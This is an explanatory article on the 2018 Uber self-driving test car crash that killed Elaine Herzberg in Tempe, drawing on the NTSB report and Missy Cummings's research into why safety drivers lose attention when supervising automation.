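# Missy Cummings on the 2018 Uber self-driving crash and the limits of safety drivers

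## The Tempe crash and the safety driver's job

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a person to sit at the wheel and take over if the car made a mistake. For five of the last six seconds before the crash, that employee was looking down towards where she had put her phone. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had spent years studying people who supervise machines, said that such inattention was to be expected, because people cannot reliably monitor automation for long. How well that explains the crash depends partly on psychology and partly on what the car did, what the job demanded and how closely Uber supervised her. The fullest account of those facts is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System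 and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but does not regulate.

Cummings was a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999, according to George Mason University, and one of the first women to fly the Navy's fighters. Duncombe's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for Physics Today, recounts her switch from the A-4, whose control surfaces she moved directly, to the F-18, in which a computer translates the pilot's stick movements. By her account, an average of one person a month died during her three years on the F-18, always through some failure between human and machine. "You're not sure who's in control," she told Duncombe. She took a doctorate in systems engineering in 2004, taught at MIT and then at Duke University, and studied how people work with drones and other unmanned vehicles. *Hands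 Off* (2016), her testimony to a US Senate committee, lists her as director of Duke's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory. Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research* (2018) covered her briefing to congressional staff 17 days after the crash, when she still held that post. She was later senior safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. She joined George Mason University in 2023, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Missy Cummings Takes AI to New Heights at George Mason University* (2023), and directs its autonomy and robotics center.

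### What a safety driver does

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a 2017 Volvo XC90, a sport utility vehicle, with an experimental automated driving system, meaning sensors and software that steer, brake and accelerate a car without a driver. On routes that Uber had mapped in advance, the system changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights. A safety driver, whom the investigators call an "operator", is the developer's employee who sits at the wheel of such a test car and takes over when the system makes a mistake. Driver assistance, by contrast, refers to features in cars on sale to the public that steer and control speed while the owner keeps watching the road.

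According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, watch everything the car did, and take control if it ran a red light, strayed into another lane or did anything else unsafe. They also logged errors and near misses on a tablet. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* quotes a guideline from California's motor vehicle department that described much the same job, in which the driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car and can take manual control immediately.

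An ordinary driver steers and adjusts speed all the time, so she has to watch the road, and if she looks away for long the car starts to drift. A safety driver gets no such reminder, because the car holds its lane whether she is looking or not. In an emergency, she also can't simply brake when she sees a pedestrian ahead, as an ordinary driver would. She has to judge whether the car has registered the pedestrian too and is about to brake by itself, and any time she spends deciding leaves less time to stop. Uber's expectations made this judgement even harder. According to the NTSB, the company wanted operators to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was truly imminent, and not merely because the software had misclassified something.

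The owner of a car with driver assistance has the same duty to watch as a safety driver, but she has bought a finished product, uses it when she likes and still handles much of the traffic herself. The safety driver spends a whole shift supervising a prototype that is being tested to find its failures. Because the prototype handles nearly everything, she has less to do between failures. She should benefit from having an employer, who can train her, give her a partner and check whether she is paying attention, whereas a carmaker has far less control over its customers.

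### The crash, second by second

The car had been on public roads for about 39 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. It had driven itself without a break for the last 19 minutes. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the median at a point without a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what came next from the system's logs and a camera facing the operator.

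| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picks up an unknown object; the system treats it as new and stationary |
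| 4.2 | 44.8 | New classification: vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle; the system predicts that it will travel along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New classification: bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle; predicted path along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
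| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The one-second hold ends; an alert sounds as the system starts a plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The loss of speed in the table came from a right turn that the system had planned at the next junction, not from a reaction to Herzberg. The NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

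The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed for more than four seconds to work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects of that class and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually travel along it, so the system assigned them that goal. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, and her earlier positions would have shown this, but each reclassification erased them.

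Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian would have helped, but less than one might expect, because Uber's software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could infer such a crossing only from observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian throughout. It never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people cross in the middle of the block. It trained its operators for this with motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers on the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to allow for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised system recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. A company's simulation of its own fix is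 not strong evidence, but it is consistent with the logs, which indicate that the problem was in prediction rather than detection.

### Why the car did not brake

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had more or less correctly determined that something was in the way and that the car was going to hit it. Its response followed rules that Uber had written for emergencies.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. No alert sounded when the second began. After it ended, if braking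 within both limits could still prevent the collision, the system braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

The one-second hold has reasonably drawn attention, but the system's braking limits also mattered. At the maximum build-up rate of 5 m/s³, braking would take 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, and the car had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the hold, a system starting from no braking would have cut the car's speed by only about 8 mph in that time. The tires and road allowed considerably harder braking, since Tempe police measured an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) in the crash area. Uber later removed the hold, quadrupled the permitted build-up rate, and let the system brake hard to lessen an impact it could not avoid.

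The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg and the operator had already looked up. Popular Science, drawing on the NTSB's preliminary findings of May 2018, had reported that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and could not alert the operator. The final report corrected both points, though the correction changes almost nothing for the operator.

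The Volvo's factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with both of its systems on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations, mostly because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

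Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, and the test car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated brakes came on. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, restaged the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and there too the Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly. The two systems did conflict, but by December 2018 Uber had resolved this by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority.

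This left the operator as the only working safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, with a clear view, and full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of her. That is enough time for an alert driver, but it leaves little margin for one who must also decide whether the car is about to respond on its own.

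### How Uber staffed and supervised its test cars

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat alongside with a laptop, following the route and noting anything unusual. Then Uber installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. The operator in the Tempe crash switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before Herzberg's death. She no longer had a colleague who could help watch the road and would have noticed a television show playing on a phone, and she now had a work reason to look away from the road now and then.

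The route was an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and this operator had done it 73 times. According to the NTSB, the loop made up 18 percent of her driving hours, and she had spent 152 of her 234 hours in the test cars in autonomous mode. Her regular shift ran from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., four days a week. Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of driving and recommended one every two and a half hours. On the night of the crash she had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. This matters for any explanation that relies on the vigilance decrement, the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch.

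Uber banned hand-held phones in its test cars, and posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the rule. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but nothing analyzed the footage during the drive, so no alarm sounded if she looked away. Supervisors could watch the recordings afterwards, but they told the NTSB that they seldom did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's disciplinary scheme prescribed dismissal for handling a phone while operating a test car, but the company dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. Uber did not have real-time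 driver monitoring until testing resumed in December 2018. The new system sounded a chime and sent a report to the supervisor when an operator looked away for several seconds.

Recordings from the night of the crash show how little the ban achieved. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the center console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no activity then. Her phone lay out of the camera's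 view, so the evidence about it comes from video of her putting it there before the drive and records of her account streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

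## Why people stop watching a machine that usually works

Four years before the crash, Cummings and Jason Ryan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in the magazine TR News that drivers could not be counted on to supervise automated cars. She attached the article, "Who Is in Charge?" (2014), to her Senate testimony in 2016. Together with what she later told reporters about driver assistance, it gives an argument in five steps:

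1. People need some stimulation to keep their attention on a task.
2. Automation that works well takes most of that stimulation away.
3. People with too little to do look for stimulation elsewhere.
4. When the automation fails, they may have only seconds to notice and respond.
5. A person watching over automation is therefore an unreliable safeguard.

The argument doesn't depend on the person being lazy or badly trained. Cummings and Ryan applied it to airline pilots as well as ordinary drivers, and most of their examples came from aviation.

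### What happens in the cockpit

In the autumn of 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Flight 188 talked while the autopilot flew the plane. They opened their laptops to look something up, misdialed a radio frequency, missed at least one text message from air traffic control and flew past Minneapolis, their destination. They realized their mistake only when a flight attendant asked about the landing time. The case shows boredom turning into distraction, but not the danger of having only seconds to respond, because the pilots had time to turn back and the only result was a late landing.

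Cummings and Ryan were also worried about mode confusion, in which a person acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 were so occupied with a faulty indicator light that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. A safety driver can make a similar mistake by assuming that the car has registered a pedestrian. Cummings and Ryan also warned that people who rely on automation lose their skills, which is why the Federal Aviation Administration had advised pilots to fly by hand more often. Skill loss probably mattered little in Tempe, where the operator only had to brake. Reaction time is more relevant. They estimated that even a perfectly attentive person needs half a second to act after seeing a situation develop.

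The vigilance decrement affects even people who are trying to watch. With automation complacency, people try less hard, checking an automated system less often because it has usually worked. The habit can carry over from one shift to the next, so a safety driver who has done the same loop dozens of times may be complacent before she sets off. Complacency seems to describe what happened in Tempe better, because there is little sign that the operator began the drive attentive and then lost focus. A television show streamed on her account for almost the whole drive, and her longest look down came only about 16 minutes after the car reached public roads.

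### From "predictable" to "never"

Cummings's claims about driver assistance grew stronger over time. In May 2016, Tesla driver Joshua Brown died in Florida when neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a turning truck. Cummings told the Associated Press that systems would have accidents like Brown's if they relied on a human to see something and act in less than several seconds (Lowy, 2016, *Are humans ready for self-driving cars?*). In 2019, she told Business Insider that relying on people to intervene in any safety-critical role was a red herring. She said people were "never going to be able to do it reliably enough" to make such systems safe for the road.

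Her argument more directly supports the weaker claim that lapses of attention are predictable. If enough people supervise dependable automation for long enough, many of them will look away much of the time, and whoever relies on them should plan for it. Evidence of frequent lapses is enough to establish that. Showing that people will never be reliable enough also requires a standard for "enough" and a reason to think that no training, selection or equipment could meet it.

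One possible standard is whether drivers crash less often with automation than without it. Business Insider quoted Tesla's figures for the last quarter of 2018 of one accident per 2.91 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.58 million miles in Teslas without it. These figures don't settle the matter because they don't account for where people use Autopilot, though they would count heavily against Cummings if the comparison were like for like.

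Her 2019 remark was also about customers in cars on sale to the public, particularly at higher speeds. In the same interview, she said she was "a big fan of slow-speed autonomy". Employers can choose, train and check on safety drivers, so her "never" about customers doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Cummings had used simulated drones to test the link between boredom and distraction. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports a four-hour experiment in which the software needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

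Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three, and 30 produced complete data. Each participant supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched a map for targets. The software planned the routes and periodically prompted the operator to approve a new plan. The operator also labeled targets as hostile or friendly and authorized missile launches. Little happened, because a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map and only one new target became available each hour. Participants could use their phones, read, eat, talk to each other or browse the internet on a second screen. They earned $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

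Hart coded the video recordings and found that participants were distracted, paying no attention to the simulation, 44 percent of the time. They were focused on it 34 percent of the time and watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for the other 22 percent. They spent less time focused as the session went on. The required tasks would have filled less than 2 percent of the four hours, but participants spent 11 percent working with the software, whether it prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30. They were looking for stimulation, as Cummings's argument predicts, though some found it in the task itself.

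The scores support her argument less clearly. The best performer was focused for most of the session, and Cummings called her "the person we'd like to clone" in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. But the runner-up, who switched periodically between the simulation and other things, scored only 1 percent lower, and four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. Across the group, people who focused more tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest and only marginally significant. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people could manage the distraction of boring work if they switched their attention efficiently.

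It is unclear how much of the time the runner-up was distracted. The 2013 paper reports almost a third, but *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, a follow-up that Cummings co-wrote with Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and others, reports about 45 percent, against 10 percent for the winner. The higher figure fits the finding about the top five better, since the winner can't have been one of the four.

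The follow-up also showed how much people differ. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions on much the same simulation, with chimes in one session to draw their attention back to the screen. The chimes brought no clear benefit, largely because the students were distracted only 12 percent of the time. Mkrtchyan and colleagues noted that most of them scored low on a test of proneness to boredom. Nine students are a small sample, but the gap between 12 and 44 percent suggests that choosing the right people could substantially reduce distraction. This is evidence against "never", but not against the claim that lapses are predictable in an ordinary workforce.

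Switching does not always work either, even in slow jobs. *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, by Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, describes an experiment from the MIT laboratory where Cummings had worked. In it, 36 people each watched a simulated nuclear reactor for four hours and had to deal with one alarm. Of the 18 people without phones, books or internet, 14 cleared the alarm, compared with 8 of the 18 who had them. The success rate also fell from 92 percent when the alarm came after an hour and a half to 58 percent when it came after two and a half hours. But the share of time participants spent distracted before the alarm did not predict how well they handled it.

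### When there are only seconds

Looking away is safe only if the person looks back while there is still time to act. In the drone simulation, a target that appeared while the operator was reading was still there a minute later, and the delay lowered the operator's score by a few points. In Tempe, the NTSB estimated that once Herzberg came into clear view, the operator had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking and still stop in time. The operator was also switching her attention back and forth, but several of her looks down in the last few minutes before the crash lasted longer than that.

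A simplified calculation shows how quickly the chance disappears. At 40 mph, a car travels 17.9 meters per second. The calculation assumes that the driver takes Cummings and Ryan's half-second to respond and that the brakes then slow the car at a steady 7 m/s², which is hard braking but less than the road in Tempe allowed. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 23 meters. The car travels another 9 meters in the half-second before braking, so it needs about 32 meters to stop.

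| Seconds before impact when the driver sees the danger | Distance to the pedestrian (meters) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 100 | Stops 68 meters short |
| 3.9 | 70 | Stops 38 meters short |
| 1.2 | 21 | Hits her at about 27 mph |
| 0.5 | 9 | Hits her at 40 mph |

A driver who sees the danger less than about 1.8 seconds before impact can't stop in time, however fast she reacts. The 5.6 seconds in the first row is when the Uber car's radar detected Herzberg, not when a person could first have seen her. A fairer figure for the operator is 3.9 seconds, when the car came out of the curve. The margin was tighter than the table suggests, because the car was going about 44 mph and the driver also had to judge whether it was about to brake by itself.

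Half a second is also a best case. According to Visual Expert, a website with an analysis of the Uber crash, almost all studies find that supervisors take longer to respond the longer the automation has been driving. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), participants did visual tasks of different lengths and then saw a road scene. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how fast they detected an imminent hazard. If that holds on real roads, the main danger of looking down is the time lost while looking away. The Tempe operator looked up about one second before the crash, so a quick recovery could not have helped her much.

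### How well drivers watch automated cars

Monitoring a drone or a reactor differs from monitoring a car on a city street, but psychologists were testing drivers too. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* appeared online on 7 March 2018, eleven days before Herzberg's death. Its participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful.

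Researchers at Texas Tech and Rice universities measured the decline in a second simulation. According to Rice Magazine's *Attention, Drivers!*, 60 licensed drivers had to spot cars that had stopped at intersections with their front ends sticking out into the lane. Their accuracy dropped by between 7 and 21 percent over 40 minutes, depending on the version of the task, and even in the first ten minutes it was at best about 88 percent. Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second. Cummings's argument depends only on lapses by people who turn to something else, but these participants' accuracy fell even though the researchers had taken away their phones and they were trying to watch the road with nothing else to do.

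The task was artificial, though. A parked car emerged from fog every two or four seconds and stayed visible for about a third of a second, and the dangerous ones stuck out by little more than a foot. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had much longer to see Herzberg. The 88 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how well safety drivers do on the road, but it is useful for thinking about what "reliable enough" means. If a prototype makes 100 dangerous errors and its safety driver catches 88, she prevents most of the possible crashes and is well worth having in the car, but 12 errors still get through, so she is a poor choice as the only safeguard.

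The decline in vigilance has also been found on real roads, not only in simulators. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four models with driver assistance, including the Volvo XC90, the model Uber had converted. The drivers did a detection task both with the automation on and while driving manually, and their performance declined more over time with the automation on. However, the task measured responses to a test signal, which is not the same as noticing a pedestrian.

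But drivers don't always look away. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator. With the automation on, participants looked more at a tablet that displayed what the car was doing, but the time they spent looking at the scene ahead did not differ significantly from manual driving. In a 2024 study they cite, 41 percent of glances were on the road under automation, compared with 75 percent in manual driving. Cai and colleagues gave their participants no other activity, whereas most earlier experiments had included one, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. That would fit the reactor study, where people did better without their phones. But drivers can watch the road and still miss a hazard, as the Texas Tech participants showed.

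### Boredom or overload

Cummings attributes the lapses to boredom, which psychologists call the underload explanation. The rival explanation, overload, is that watching for rare events is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Overload predicts that people will perform worse when they have more to do, while underload predicts that they will perform better. In the Texas Tech simulation, participants detected fewer hazards when cars appeared twice as often, which fits overload. But overload also predicts that performance will decline more steeply over time at the faster pace, and it did not do so significantly over the 40 minutes, so the case for overload is incomplete.

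In *Boring But Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) had 117 people look for hazards in a 45-minute driving video. Some had an extra task related to driving, some had an unrelated one, and a control group had none. Performance declined over time, but less so in the group with the unrelated task. Overload alone would not explain why an extra task helped, and boredom alone would not explain why the driving task didn't. Mishler and Chen concluded that both contributed to the decline and suggested occasional short breaks with something other than driving. But if a lone safety driver took such a break in moving traffic, nobody would be watching the road.

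Conversation may be safer, since a person can talk while looking at the road. For *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2026), Cockram, Yu and colleagues drove 40 people around a closed track for 50 minutes in an automated prototype, with a trained safety driver beside each one. Near the end, 25 participants had a two-minute chat with an AI voice assistant that asked, for instance, what they could see around them. The researchers concluded from sleepiness ratings, video and interviews that the chat helped people stay alert. Such evidence is weaker than a test of whether participants would have caught a failure.

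Whether lapses come from boredom or overload matters for remedies, since a bored person needs more to do and an overloaded one needs rest, but it barely changes Cummings's conclusion. If overload is part of the cause, her conclusion is stronger, because even a conscientious safety driver who never touches her phone will get worse at the job. The studies give good evidence that lapses are common and start within the first half hour, so anyone who employs safety drivers should expect them. But the studies don't show that people can never do the job reliably enough. The attentive MIT students and the benefit of Mishler and Chen's unrelated task both suggest that the size of the problem depends partly on who is watching and under what conditions.

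## How Cummings divided responsibility for the crash

Cummings said that both the car and its safety driver had failed, but she described only the driver's failure as expected. Her first comments, made before Tempe police released any video, were about the technology. She told The Drive, in *Uber Pedestrian Death Might Force Self-Driving Car Makers to Pump the Brakes*, that perception systems were "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that delays the rest of a project. She said that researchers were still finding new weaknesses in these systems and that companies were moving too fast. She had released a paper on the subject the day after the crash.

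On 21 March 2018, police released a short video from two of the car's cameras, one facing the road and one facing the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Cummings told CNN that the video pointed to serious problems with Uber's system and with a safety driver "not being able to pay attention, which is to be expected". According to CNN's report, which WTVR carried the next day as *Experts say crash video shows Uber’s failure to protect pedestrian* (2018), she also said that Herzberg had made clear progress across several lanes and that Uber's system should have detected her. She added that people can come to trust automation too much and may not be ready to take over quickly.

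Cummings told the Wall Street Journal that Vasquez had been "eyes down most of the time, indicating complacency", a remark that Futurism's *What's More Dangerous Than a Human Driving a Car?* quoted in April. Vasquez did look down for most of the last few seconds before the crash, but the NTSB reported that she did so for about a third of the whole drive.

Cummings did not excuse Vasquez in these remarks or say whether Vasquez's failure was worse than the car's. If Vasquez's inattention was to be expected, Uber was wrong to depend on her attention, but Cummings did not state that conclusion.

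### How the first explanations held up

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, at first thought that perhaps nobody could have prevented the crash. She told the San Francisco Chronicle on 19 March that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". *Software reportedly at fault in Uber’s fatal self-driving accident*, published by Vision Systems Design, quotes her alongside several engineers. Moir relied on video from the car, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. She called her analysis preliminary and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

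The video alone gave reason to doubt her. In IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018), the transportation researcher Noah Goodall estimated that Herzberg had crossed about 42 feet of road before the car hit her. That would take more than 10 seconds at a walking pace and more than three even at a fast run.

The street was also much brighter than it looked on camera. On the night of 22 March, police stationed an officer in dark clothes at the edge of the road with a bicycle. A second officer, driving the Uber car at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet away, according to the NTSB. The second officer knew where to look and was barely moving, so 637 feet is an upper limit on how far away an ordinary driver would have seen a pedestrian. But a car going 44 mph takes nearly ten seconds to cover that distance. Somerville (2018) reported in *Uber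 driver was watching video just before fatal self-driving crash* that Tempe police had concluded by June that the crash was "entirely avoidable".

Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT's AgeLab, told CNN that the crash might have been an edge case, a rare situation the system had never learned to handle. He said a faulty sensor or algorithm was also possible. He was half right about the edge case, because Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, but Uber knew to expect them. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along roughly 500 feet of Mill Avenue near the crash site. A nearby musical event probably raised the total, and not all of these people necessarily crossed the road, but pedestrians were not unusual there.

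Raj Rajkumar, who works on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, came closer. He told Bloomberg that lidar works better in the dark, without glare from the sun, so it would certainly have detected an obstacle. He therefore suspected the classification software, and the car's logs later showed that it had repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg. But he pictured her standing still on the median, when she was already about 10 feet into the road when the radar first detected her. He also thought the car would have braked hard if it had recognized a pedestrian. That gave Uber too much credit, because its software handled jaywalkers poorly and delayed hard braking for one second.

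In Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots*, Rajkumar found it puzzling that a car always looking for obstacles in its path could miss one. The NTSB's timeline shows how this happened. The software was tracking an obstacle but did not place any part of it in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

Cummings was right that both the system and the driver had failed. Whether perception was the weak part depends on how it is defined. The car detected that something was there, but the NTSB uses "perception" to cover detection, classification and path prediction together, and in that sense perception is where the car first went wrong. A perception failure still doesn't account for Uber's decisions to delay emergency braking and to switch off Volvo's own braking system. Nobody could have learned of those decisions from the video, though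 Michael Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, came close when he told CNN that even a standard automatic braking system should have at least hit the brakes.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

In its final report, adopted in November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively and lacking adequate ways to counter automation complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

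The criticism of Uber's safety culture rested on specific omissions. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. Its head of operations assessed those risks without a background in safety management. Uber's rules required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene that night. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her, but the missing tests are further evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules. Arizona did not check whether Uber enforced them either, since it required no application from a company that tested with a person in the car.

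The level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment, and the NTSB thought this may have affected her decision to cross. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but a brick pattern there looked like a path, and the city later replaced it with rocks.

The list of causes omits the software's errors, although Cummings had mentioned the system before the driver. The NTSB reasoned that developers should expect a prototype to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. This is a sensible way to think about testing, and it makes Uber's decisions about braking and supervision more important than the misclassification. It also makes it harder to see why the driver, who was one safeguard, should be the probable cause while Uber, which removed other safeguards, only contributed.

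Marc Green, who analyzed the crash on the Visual Expert website, objects to the NTSB naming Vasquez as the probable cause. In *Death By Uber 4*, he points out that the NTSB did so even though it accepted that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had put her in that position. He suspects that "probable cause" is a technical term for whatever came last before the accident. If so, the label describes the order of events, but many readers will take it as a judgment of blame. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

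Green prefers to ask who had the best opportunity to prevent the death, measured by time and knowledge. Uber had months to design safer tests, while Vasquez had a few seconds to react. By the same standard, he places heavy responsibility on Herzberg, who could have waited for a gap in the traffic. He also notes that her crossing was as close in time to the collision as Vasquez's inattention, so the NTSB did not apply its apparent rule consistently.

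His criticism of the ranking is persuasive. The NTSB supported its finding by noting that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But judging by Volvo's simulation, the company's braking system would probably have done much the same, and a second employee in the car might have too. That kind of test identifies several failures that mattered but doesn't establish that any of them was the main one.

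Green goes too far, however, when he argues that Vasquez could expect the car to warn her in time. Her job was to catch the system's mistakes, including those it had not recognized and so could not warn her about. He also calls it nonsense to suppose that anyone could stay focused on the same road for 73 circuits. But she drove those circuits over many shifts, with breaks, and the NTSB faulted her for looking at her phone, not for failing to concentrate perfectly.

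### The case against Vasquez

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as David Shepardson reported for Reuters. The charge carried a minimum of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offense would become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

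Uber faced no criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's office found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no trial jury weighed her conduct against Uber's or heard arguments like Green's that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg.

Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer and engineer who studies automated driving, said that charging the driver did not vindicate Uber "in any way". In Stanford CIS's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, he described a vicious cycle in which the driver wrongly assumed that the software would be vigilant and its designers wrongly assumed that the driver would be. He argued that the companies developing these cars are driving them, morally if not legally.

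The facts fit the part of Smith's account about the designers especially well. Uber meant the one-second hold on braking partly to let the driver take over, but gave her no signal that it had begun. The part about the driver is an inference about what Vasquez was thinking, though her long looks away from the road make it plausible. Smith's account also explains how two safeguards can protect less well than one, since each is weaker when somebody is counting on the other.

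### A lapse or a choice

Cummings spoke to CNN three months before police disclosed what they had found in Vasquez's streaming records. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) described a 318-page police report alleging that Vasquez had a television talent show playing on her phone and did not look up until half a second before impact. The NTSB later put that last glance at about one second before impact.

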